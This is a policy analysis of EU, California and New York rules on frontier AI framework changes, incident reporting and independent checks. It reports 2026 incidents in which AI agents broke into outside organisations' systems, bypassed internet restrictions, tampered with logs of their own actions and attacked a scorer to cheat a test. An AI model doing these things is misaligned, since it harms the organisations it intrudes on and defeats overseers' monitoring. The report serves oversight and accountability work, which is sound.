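The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and further duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced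 models and contains the rules on frameworks and model reports.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. No Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, is on the list. Companies that did not sign must still obey the AI Act if they offer their models in Europe, but they have to show their compliance some other way, and the Code's detailed commitments don't bind them.

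An earlier copy of the European Commission's list had 28 names besides xAI. The current list omits eight of those and adds one. None of the eight is a leading developer, and some may have signed without offering a model that the Act covers. The Commission doesn't explain the changes alongside the list, so an outsider has to compare the two copies to notice that anyone left.

### What signatories owe the AI Office

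*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out two main documents. One is a safety framework, which has to be more specific than its Californian counterpart. The developer must define tiers of systemic risk, justify them, and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

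Every update to the framework, however small, must include a changelog "describing how and why" the framework has changed, with a version number and the date. Signatories must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, unredacted access to the new text within five business days of confirming it. The text is confirmed once it has received the company's internal approvals, so the five days can start before anything is public.

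It is less clear whether the changelog has to itemise each change. A single sentence about "updated testing procedures" loosely describes how the framework has changed, but Samwald and colleagues ask readers to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which favours a fuller list. Either way, the AI Office has both versions of the framework and can compare them itself.

At least every 12 months, a signatory must also assess whether its framework is still adequate and whether it has followed it, including any instances of non-adherence and the reasons for them. This assessment would help outsiders judge a company's conduct. But the five-day rule, which covers the framework and its updates, contains no mention of the assessment, so the AI Office may have to ask for it.

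The other document is the Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on the market. Here the Code comes much closer to requiring the details needed to support a safety claim. The developer must describe the versions of the model that it sells or uses, including how their safeguards and risks differ, and provide the system prompt. It must supply all test results relevant to systemic risk, explain how it ran and scored each test, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. It must also state the conditions under which its argument that the risk is acceptable would no longer hold.

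In the Code, "model" includes the most advanced versions, versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions, so a developer can't describe only the well-protected product that customers see.

The developer must update the report if something, such as further training or access to new tools, has materially undermined its argument for accepting the risk. If the developer causes this by deliberately changing a model, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before it offers the changed model. It must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update needs its own changelog. The Code defines what triggers an update, whereas California leaves each developer to describe when an update is big enough to report.

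The Code lets the AI Office allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer immediately supplies an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The Code also lets smaller companies provide less detail.

### What the European public sees

The public gets far less information, because signatories have to publish summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a Model Report summary if the model qualifies as no riskier than one already shown to be safe.

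An outsider therefore can't count on seeing the changelog, the version number or the test samples. A developer could reasonably conclude that publishing a summary of the current framework is enough. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also requires developers to keep some documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market, but this documentation is for the AI Office, and the public has no right under the chapter to see old versions.

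Confidentiality keeps dangerous details from the public, but the public then has to trust the AI Office to read the reports properly. California's approach gives researchers and journalists more information, but developers don't have to send the state their revised frameworks, so the state itself receives little.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, by requesting information, demanding access to models and ordering recalls, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. For models already on the market in August 2025, enforcement begins in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

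The power to request information may be the most useful of these for checking a revision. Signatories have promised to record the key decisions in their risk assessments and the tests behind them, and to provide these records on request. The AI Office could ask a company when it first proposed a new threshold, which models it was testing at the time and how those models scored under the old threshold, none of which a reader of a changelog can find out.

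Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the ceiling is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

For companies that signed the Code, the European Commission has said it will focus on whether they adhere to it. Bertuzzi reported that signatories were expected to get less scrutiny and smaller fines. However, adherence to the Code doesn't conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act.

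### New York's RAISE Act

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York has followed it closely. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating amendments with lawmakers, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* lists the amending bill as Chapter 96 of the laws of 2026.

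The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals and replaces the article that the legislature passed in 2025, which was the main text of the act. Commentary from 2025 may therefore describe provisions that no longer exist. The part of the codified law reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* matches the amending bill.

Most of the new text is almost word for word the same as SB 53. Both define a frontier model and a large frontier developer the same way, require the same report at release, give developers 30 days to justify a material modification, and ban misleading statements with a good-faith exception. A developer that complies with California's law will already meet most of New York's requirements.

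New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. A vague paragraph that passes in California might therefore fail in New York. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research.

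New York also sets up an office, funded by the large developers, within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years or when the information in it materially changes. The statement must identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contact people, none of which is information about a model. The office can also require other information, presumably including the version number of the developer's current framework. If it did, developers would have to tell the state whenever they revised their frameworks.

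Another bill, New York's *Senate Bill S10456*, concerns minimum standards for the frameworks. The lack of such standards is the biggest gap in both states' laws. The bill was still in committee in June 2026.

### The duties compared

In this table, "yes" means the text clearly imposes the duty, and "unclear" means the duty is conditional or depends on how one reads the text. The European column applies only to companies that signed the safety and security chapter.

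| Duty | SB 53, California | EU Code | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the framework and a report on each new model | Yes | Unclear: summaries only, where necessary | Yes |
| Date each revision of the framework | No | Yes | No |
| Identify the model version tested | No | Yes, to the AI Office | No |
| Justify a material change to the framework | Yes | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes |
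| List each change | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Keep old versions public | No | No | No |
| Tell the regulator about a revision | No | Yes, within five business days | Unclear: depends on the new office |

Keeping old versions public would probably be the cheapest duty to add, since the developer already has the files.

### A threshold revised two days before a release

An invented revision to a developer's framework illustrates these duties. A large developer that has signed the Code tests its models on laboratory problems involving dangerous viruses. Version 4 of its framework allows two attempts at each problem and sets the danger threshold at 50%. If a model crosses the threshold, the company "will" delay releasing it until stronger safeguards are in place.

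On Monday 14 September 2026 the board approves version 5. The threshold is now 60%, the model gets one attempt at each problem, and the company "may" delay the release of a model that crosses it. On Wednesday the company releases a model that it would have had to delay under version 4. The model solves 45% of the problems with one attempt and 64% with two.

In California, the company has until 14 October to publish version 5 and a justification. It writes that it has raised its biological threshold from 50% to 60% because experts judged the test problems easier than real laboratory work. This is true, and critics can challenge it by asking who the experts were or whether the problems are really so easy.

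But the higher threshold made no difference to this model, so critics would be arguing about the wrong change. The model scored 64% with two attempts, above both the old and new thresholds, and 45% with one attempt, below both. The company avoided the delay because it had halved the number of attempts, which it didn't mention. A full list of changes would have had three entries, each marked as weaker, including "attempts per problem: two, now one". Anyone who read that entry beside the test results could have seen why there was no delay.

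The company must publish a transparency report on the day of the release, when its website may still show version 4 of its framework. One could argue that the company must comply with the framework it has published, so version 4 binds it until version 5 is public, and the release broke the law. The company would reply that the legislature gave it 30 days to publish a modification, and so expected some modifications to apply before they were public. The statute doesn't settle this. If the company reports that the model is "below our threshold" without mentioning the new rule, the Attorney General could also argue that the statement is misleading.

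In Europe, the AI Office should receive the Model Report by Wednesday and version 5 by the following Monday, 21 September. Even if the changelog is no more informative than the Californian justification, the Office can find the change in the number of attempts by comparing version 5 with version 4, which it already has. The report also shows how the company ran the test, and the Office can ask for the score with two attempts.

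The Code may even forbid a change this late. A signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, which here means by 2 September. If that deadline applies to revisions, it works rather like a notice period, though only the company's own board receives the notice. However, Samwald and colleagues put the deadline in the passage on creating a framework, so it may apply only to the original version.

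The European public might see none of this. An outsider would have the best chance of spotting the change by saving version 4 from the company's website before October and comparing it with the text that California requires the company to publish.

### Federal law

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A secrecy clause in a defence contract, for example, could take precedence over a duty to publish.

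In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed a statute that overrides SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Developers should therefore assume that both apply, but a court ruling or a new federal law could change that quickly.

### Enforcement so far

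No lawsuit or penalty under SB 53 has become widely known. The best-known accusation, the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, doesn't appear to have led to a public finding. New York can't enforce its law until January 2027.

The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a fine or a recall under its new powers either. This is weak evidence of inactivity, because the Commission has had the powers only since August and can question a company without telling the public. Because such questioning can be private, outsiders also can't tell whether the AI Office has read the changelogs it receives or asked about anything in them.

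Until somebody brings a case, developers will decide in practice which modifications are "material" and which models are "substantially modified". A public decision on either term would probably change what they publish more than a larger maximum fine would.

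## How outsiders learn of incidents and internal use

SB 53 requires a public report on a model only when the developer releases it. If something goes wrong before then, or with a model that never comes out, outsiders usually depend on the developer to tell them.

### Why unreleased models are hard to watch

Anyone with an account can test a released model, and users can post strange answers, as they did when GPT-4o started flattering people. Outsiders have no such access to a model in training. Its logs are on the developer's servers, and the public may not know it exists. One of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, as OpenAI (2026) later explained, so the company was never due to publish a system card for it.

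Developers also switch off filters for some internal tests, so the models that outsiders know least about are sometimes the least restricted.

Outsiders can still notice what a model does to their own computers, but in 2026 they mostly didn't. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. The two that Anthropic had reached by the time it published hadn't detected anything. An OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the agency that runs it didn't notice. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have become known if the company hadn't sent an email.

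Hugging Face detected the intruder but couldn't tell whose it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to law enforcement and published a notice five days before OpenAI came forward.

### Six incidents in 2026

The table gives the dates as they stood at the start of December 2026.

| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected or to government | Public disclosure | Who disclosed first |
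|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Peak on 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July, and by OpenAI on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, three test incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, a fourth test incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic |
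| Google, Gemini test | May | Late July | No date given | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| OpenAI, training run | 20 September | By 25 September | None reported | By 25 September | OpenAI |

The Medicare case is the best documented, because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the sequence of events. The email came 83 days after the breach, or 84 if the breach is dated in American time and the email in Australian time. OpenAI had known about the breach for at least 29 of those days.

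OpenAI sent the email to an address for tips from the public, and Services Australia, the agency responsible, didn't pick it up for nearly 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, so the government was responsible for some of the delay. OpenAI had missed a chance to tell the government directly. The breach didn't come up when Sam Altman met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia.

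On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting incidents, along with six previously undisclosed cases (Anews, *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test*, 2026). ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* says the six are separate from the Medicare breach. By then OpenAI may have had a decent reason to leave Medicare out, since the tabled messages show that government staff were worried the company would go public before they were ready, but that can't explain the four weeks before the email.

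OpenAI moved much faster in the Hugging Face case, though it didn't know at first that it was the attacker. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. An internal alert followed on 19 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that had turned up in OpenAI's investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it already had. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says this exchange was when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced the incident a day later.

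The announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. It went through 141,006 test runs and, within a week, found and published three incidents. But the search missed a batch of test sessions. The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that the batch contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August.

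Google learned of its incident from Irregular, the security firm that ran the test. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google informed the three affected companies and the federal authorities, but said nothing in public until *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Google thought the event didn't warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped when it identified the systems as real. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems, but these three companies hadn't invited the attempt. Google also declined to say which version of Gemini was involved, so outsiders can't connect the incident to a model card.

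Few details of the 20 September incident are public. Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that an agent in a training run bypassed a restriction on internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped the run and disclosed the incident within five days, the shortest gap in the table between an incident and a developer's disclosure.

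These six are a poor guide to how many incidents there were. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and most of those organisations remain unnamed. The Reuters report carried by The Business Times also described OpenAI agents hijacking a German-language wiki, which the company had not disclosed before Reuters reported it. The table can't include incidents that developers never found, or found and kept quiet about.

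### Where the time went

Most of Anthropic's delay came before anyone at the company knew of the incidents. The earliest of the three happened by the end of April, so it went unnoticed for at least 85 days, and Anthropic then took six more to publish it. The Medicare breach went unrecorded for up to 54 days. Google didn't know for about two months, then said nothing for nearly two more.

Reporting laws mostly cover what a developer must do after it discovers an incident. Their deadlines start at discovery, so a company that never searches its logs never misses one. Anthropic and OpenAI found most of these incidents by searching old records, at some expense. In the week before it appeared at the Australian inquiry, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on a review of about 50 petabytes of data. A law that penalises late reports but doesn't require a search gives other developers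 a reason not to start one.

### Would the law have required a report?

California requires AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly, listing four kinds. Two require that someone has been hurt or killed, either through interference with a model's weights or through loss of control of a model. The third is actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which in the statute means mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially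 higher catastrophic risk.

None of the six incidents is known to have hurt anyone, so only the deception clause could apply. The Hugging Face attack comes closest to meeting it. METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that OpenAI asked to analyse the attack, told Forlini that the agents ran a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill, not their honesty, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which isn't a safety control, but the incident probably still qualifies because of how far the agents got outside their test environment. If so, a report to the state was due by 4 August. OpenAI published a blog post about the attack two weeks before that date, but the post doesn't count as a report, and outsiders can't check whether the company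 also filed one.

The Medicare breach almost certainly doesn't qualify. The agent got round an Australian website's refusals, not OpenAI's monitoring, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Marles calling the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI's 29 days would have exceeded the 15-day limit if it had applied. Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, and nothing in its account suggests that they deceived the company. Google says its model stopped by itself. In the September training incident, a model did get past one of its developer's controls, but there is no mention in the public account of deception or a higher risk of catastrophe.

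So the best-known law on AI incidents may have required a report on only one of these six incidents. One argument for a high reporting threshold is that a small state office could miss a serious case if it received a report every time an agent went astray. But when a model gets into strangers' systems and does little harm, it is a warning that the next incident could be worse. A short quarterly form for such near misses would let the office see patterns without overwhelming it with reports.

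The European Code of Practice goes somewhat further. It sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, counted from when the developer learns of its model's involvement. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. Under that deadline, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report the Hugging Face incident and until 17 August to report the Medicare one, and Anthropic would have had until 29 July. Anthropic told the affected organisations in time, but its public post came a day late. How serious a breach must be and whether the Code covers a prototype never intended for the European market are both open to argument.

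Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its definition of an incident closely follows California's, so it would probably cover no more of these cases.

None of the three sets of rules requires the developer to notify the organisation whose systems its model entered. If SB 53 had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it to California but not to Australia. Data-breach laws can require such notice when personal records are involved, but the portal held none. Australia is now considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI has said it would welcome this.

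### Who may read the reports

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services reads them, and the office or the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027 the office must also publish an anonymised, aggregated annual summary. If the definition covers as few cases as it would have covered here, that summary will be very short. Members of the public can also file reports, so an organisation in Hugging Face's position can alert the state before knowing who attacked it.

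Incident reports go to the AI Office and sometimes to national authorities in Europe, and will go to the new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York. Journalists, researchers and customers will therefore still learn about individual incidents much as they did in 2026, from the developer, the victim, a newspaper or a parliament.

### Reasons for waiting

OpenAI attributed its delay over Medicare to "validating and investigating the facts". It had given a similar answer in July, when it said it would publish a technical report once its review was complete, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The report appeared on 26 August, but Forlini noted that it still left out the prompt the agents had received.

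Some of this caution is justified. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that its models had been seeking the test's solutions. METR and Redwood later found that the agents could already produce the answers, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's early explanation of the motive was wrong or at best incomplete, but the early information about whose models had attacked whom proved correct.

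Hugging Face handled its uncertainty well. Its first notice, as Dubach describes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reported access to a limited set of internal data and said the company was still assessing the effect on customers. A fuller reconstruction followed in late July, and Hugging Face then corrected the length of the attack and the description of the data. Kwon eventually favoured the same approach for Medicare, telling the Australian inquiry on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

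Security is a better reason for withholding some details. A notice that explains how a model got in is useful to criminals until the flaw is fixed. In July, OpenAI handled this by first mentioning a flaw in another company's software without naming the product, then naming it a week later. In the Medicare case, though, security was a reason to tell the agency quickly. The agency couldn't fix a weakness it didn't know about, and anyone else who found it could have used it during the 29 or more days OpenAI spent checking facts.

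Developers also have obligations to the organisations involved. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the three organisations it had affected, and an organisation may reasonably want to warn its customers before the news reports the incident. These obligations justify delaying disclosure by a few days and leaving out names, but they are a weak reason for not disclosing an incident at all.

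A developer could safely publish quite a lot within days of telling the affected organisation:

- when the event happened and when the developer found it
- how many organisations were affected, and of what kind
- whether the model was a released one, and which safeguards were on
- whether the activity has stopped, and when the next update will come

For the Medicare incident, an initial disclosure might have read: "On 18 June an unreleased model, running without our usual safeguards, opened non-public files on a government statistics site. We found this in August and have told the operator. We are still checking what it read." OpenAI probably knew this much by 12 August. It could have described the method of entry once the operator had fixed the weakness, and the model's motives once someone had studied the transcripts.

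### What developers could disclose about internal use

An incident report describes what went wrong, but to judge whether more incidents are likely, outsiders would also need to know how the developer routinely uses its models, for example to write code, generate training data or check other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 questions for developers to answer, in four categories. It also covers publicly available models, because the risk comes from the access and tasks a model has inside the company.

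| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from released ones; scores on tests of research skill; share of computing power they use | Outsiders see a jump in ability early | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without a person steering; share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | Outsiders can estimate how far an error might spread | Rivals learn the company's methods, and critics may object to them |
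| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; results of misalignment tests | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or a misaligned model, can too |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; which behaviours staff watch for and how they would respond | Outsiders can judge the company's control over its own staff and models | Weak procedures become public, so the company may avoid examining them |

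Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the risks by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. This works well for capabilities, because a rival gains little from a rounded figure published after a short delay, but it works less well for mitigations. A developer can safely publish the summary "We monitor our internal agents", but OpenAI could have truthfully written that in early July, while its monitoring was failing to alert staff to what the agents were doing.

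The most serious of these risks is that bad publicity could discourage companies from examining their own conduct. Anthropic's search of its own records led to several days of bad headlines, which a company that hadn't searched would have avoided. Confidential review reduces that penalty, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, but a regulator may still act on what it reads.

They single out four questions as especially useful relative to the burden involved. Three ask the developer to describe something: how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, which safeguards are in place, and which behaviours the company monitors. The fourth asks what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how. It is probably the best of the four, because readers can track the proportion from one report to the next. A fall from 90% to 40% would be informative even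 to someone who knew little else about the company. The method of review matters too, since an expert who approves hundreds of changes a day isn't usefully reviewing them.

The 15 questions do not include a request for a list of recent incidents, although Charnock and colleagues say in their discussion of governance that such information would help. After the summer of 2026, a question about incidents is the obvious one to add.

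They recommend a report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. A section in each system card would be easier to produce, but it would leave out any work unrelated to the model being released.

### One report against the four categories

Anthropic's 30 July post is an incident report rather than a routine account of internal use, but it concerns models running in the company's own tests and can be compared with the same list.

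The post covers safety mitigations best. Anthropic states that the models had their normal safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring used on its public products, and it admits that real-time monitoring of the logs would have exposed the problem sooner. The information on capabilities is partial. Readers can look up two of the models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic describes the third only as "an internal research test model" and does not explain how it relates to anything released. Readers learn a good deal about one use of the models, hacking tests, and nothing about their other work. The information on governance is also partial. Anthropic describes its response, including a halt to all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs, but not who in the company can run such tests or who has to approve them.

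The post therefore touches on all four categories and covers one fairly well, for one kind of activity. Anthropic has published more about everyday use elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues cite its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. In that report, the company disclosed that staff were on average four times as productive with the model and had used it widely during the later stages of its development. It also said that the model went through a 24-hour period of alignment tests before wide internal use.

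### California's confidential summaries

SB 53 requires regular reports on internal use, but they are not public. A large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it communicates to the office in writing. California keeps these summaries, like the incident reports, out of its public records and restricts them to officials with a specific need to know.

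The statute doesn't list what a summary must contain. A developer could answer all 15 of Charnock and colleagues' questions or send a page saying it considers the risk low. The office could ask for more, and the 15 questions would be a reasonable template. New York will require similar quarterly summaries, also in confidence.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers base their public reports on these summaries, with the sensitive parts removed. This would take little work, because the text already exists. The state's officials could also easily compare what a company tells the public with what it has told them.

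## Independent checks on what developers disclose

California officials can compare a developer's public statements with what it tells the state, but the developer writes both. Outsiders can also check its statements against evidence that is harder for it to alter, such as saved copies of its web pages, its models and logs, and what its staff remember.

### How archives catch edits

An archive of policy documents saves copies of public web pages to build a dated record of their wording. The archivist decides what to save and when to publish a finding, and needs nothing from the developer except a public page.

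Around the start of March 2025, the Midas Project, which logs edits to AI companies' policies in its AI Policy Watchtower, noticed that Anthropic had deleted several voluntary commitments from its transparency hub. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that the company had made them with the Biden administration in 2023. They included pledges to share information on managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Anthropic appears to have given no notice of the deletion. Co-founder Jack Clark then said that the company still intended to honour the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). A saved copy of a page can prove a deletion like this one, but readers had only Clark's statement as evidence that the commitments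 still stood.

Open Terms Archive, which records changes to the terms of online services, has kept a collection on generative AI companies since 11 November 2025. Its software captures 56 documents from 12 services twice a day. The collection is mainly for studying how companies regulate the use of their products, so it covers terms of service better than safety frameworks. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (2026) runs a similar archive, the Transparency Hub, which automatically detects and downloads updated platform policies and uses AI to check the quality of each capture.

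These projects can end. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib*, an older collection that a law school clinic started and volunteers took over, tracked 141 documents from 48 services until 1 December 2025.

### The archiving of one replaced file

In early 2025, Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a different file under the same version number and date. Zhu listed the known versions from Meta's pages and announcements, then searched the capture history of the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves web pages, and found two different files labelled version 1.1. Zhu stored each file as published, along with its plain text and a record of where it came from.

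The next step was to compute a hash of each file, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash. The hash of the earlier Meta file begins 9fa301d and that of the later file begins 8f88ef3, so the two files can't be identical.

But different hashes don't show that anything important changed. OpenAI also replaced its Preparedness Framework file in June 2025, and the only differences were punctuation and a stray duplicate passage, so someone has to compare the texts and judge each edit. Zhu lists seven kinds of difference between the Meta files and counts two as material: the narrower scope and the new trigger for withholding a model. The others include American spelling and a change from "i.e." to "e.g." in the definition of a catastrophic outcome. Zhu treats this last edit as immaterial, although it turned a complete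 list into a list of examples, which arguably widened the definition. Both files are in the corpus, so a reader who disagrees with Zhu can check them.

### What archives miss

Two captures of a file can show that it was edited between them, but not exactly when. Meta's original file is dated 3 February and the replacement was online by 28 March, so on those dates alone the edit could have happened at any time in 53 days. Later captures of the old file would narrow that range, and twice-daily captures would reduce it to about 12 hours. If a company changes a rule in the same week that it releases a model, a wide range can make it impossible to prove which came first.

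Web archives can miss brief edits. If a company changes a page for six hours and then restores it, an archive that saves the page every 12 hours has a 50% chance of missing the change.

A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since somebody recorded the hash. It doesn't prove when the file was published, and a dishonest archivist could invent a file and hash it. Outsiders need a date recorded by someone they trust, such as the Internet Archive's capture time, and preferably a second copy from an unconnected source.

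The developer can also put a document behind a login that automatic software can't pass, or ask the Internet Archive to remove its pages. Zhu had to get one file through a gated portal and couldn't retrieve the three versions of Anthropic's compliance framework that the company had withdrawn. Open Terms Archive's generative AI collection runs from a server in Bremen, so it may also miss an edit that a company shows only to Americans.

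### How much notice platforms give

Archives can also show how companies announce changes. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) looked at YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok, mostly between August and December 2025. It classified each change by how far ahead and through which channel the company announced it, and by whether users could consent or opt out.

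The study describes 14 changes. By the dates it gives, four came with at least 30 days' notice, three with less and seven with none. LinkedIn changed its use of American users' data for AI training without announcing it even in the policy document. Researchers picked the 14 cases to illustrate the categories, so the proportion without notice may not hold for policy changes in general.

The study also mistakenly puts YouTube's use of machine learning to estimate users' ages in the column for 30 days or more. YouTube announced the change on 29 July and applied it 15 days later, on 13 August. Readers can correct the error because the study gives both dates.

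The same categories would suit safety frameworks. Meta's replaced file would go in the lowest one, for changes that a company doesn't announce anywhere.

### Evaluators on OpenAI's premises

Archives contain only what a developer has published. Independent evaluators can see more, but usually on the developer's terms. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let two METR staff and one Redwood Research employee study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) details the terms of that access.

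The three-person team spent six days on OpenAI's premises. It received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to a shared board. The transcripts were extremely long, and to read them all, each team member would have had to finish about 72 a day. The team gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable".

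OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It invited the team back after METR questioned how the company had put the data together, and again after METR reported that the data was incomplete. The extra visits improved the findings. Until the third visit, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a project stage, when it was the name of an agent that coordinated much of the cheating.

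OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It defined the relevant dates as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. A summary published under the same title by Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, lists what else the agreement excluded. The team couldn't assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training as early as May, which was also out of scope.

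METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed METR to include at most 30 verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report to the company. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response.

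METR states on the cover that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the text. Other evaluators could easily include a similar statement. METR also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but its wording is probably gentler than that of an investigator with a legal right of access would be.

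Even with these limits, the investigation corrected OpenAI's early explanation of why the agents had attacked. METR had no mandate to check OpenAI's own report on the incident and hadn't seen it before publication, so the investigation doesn't confirm that the report is accurate.

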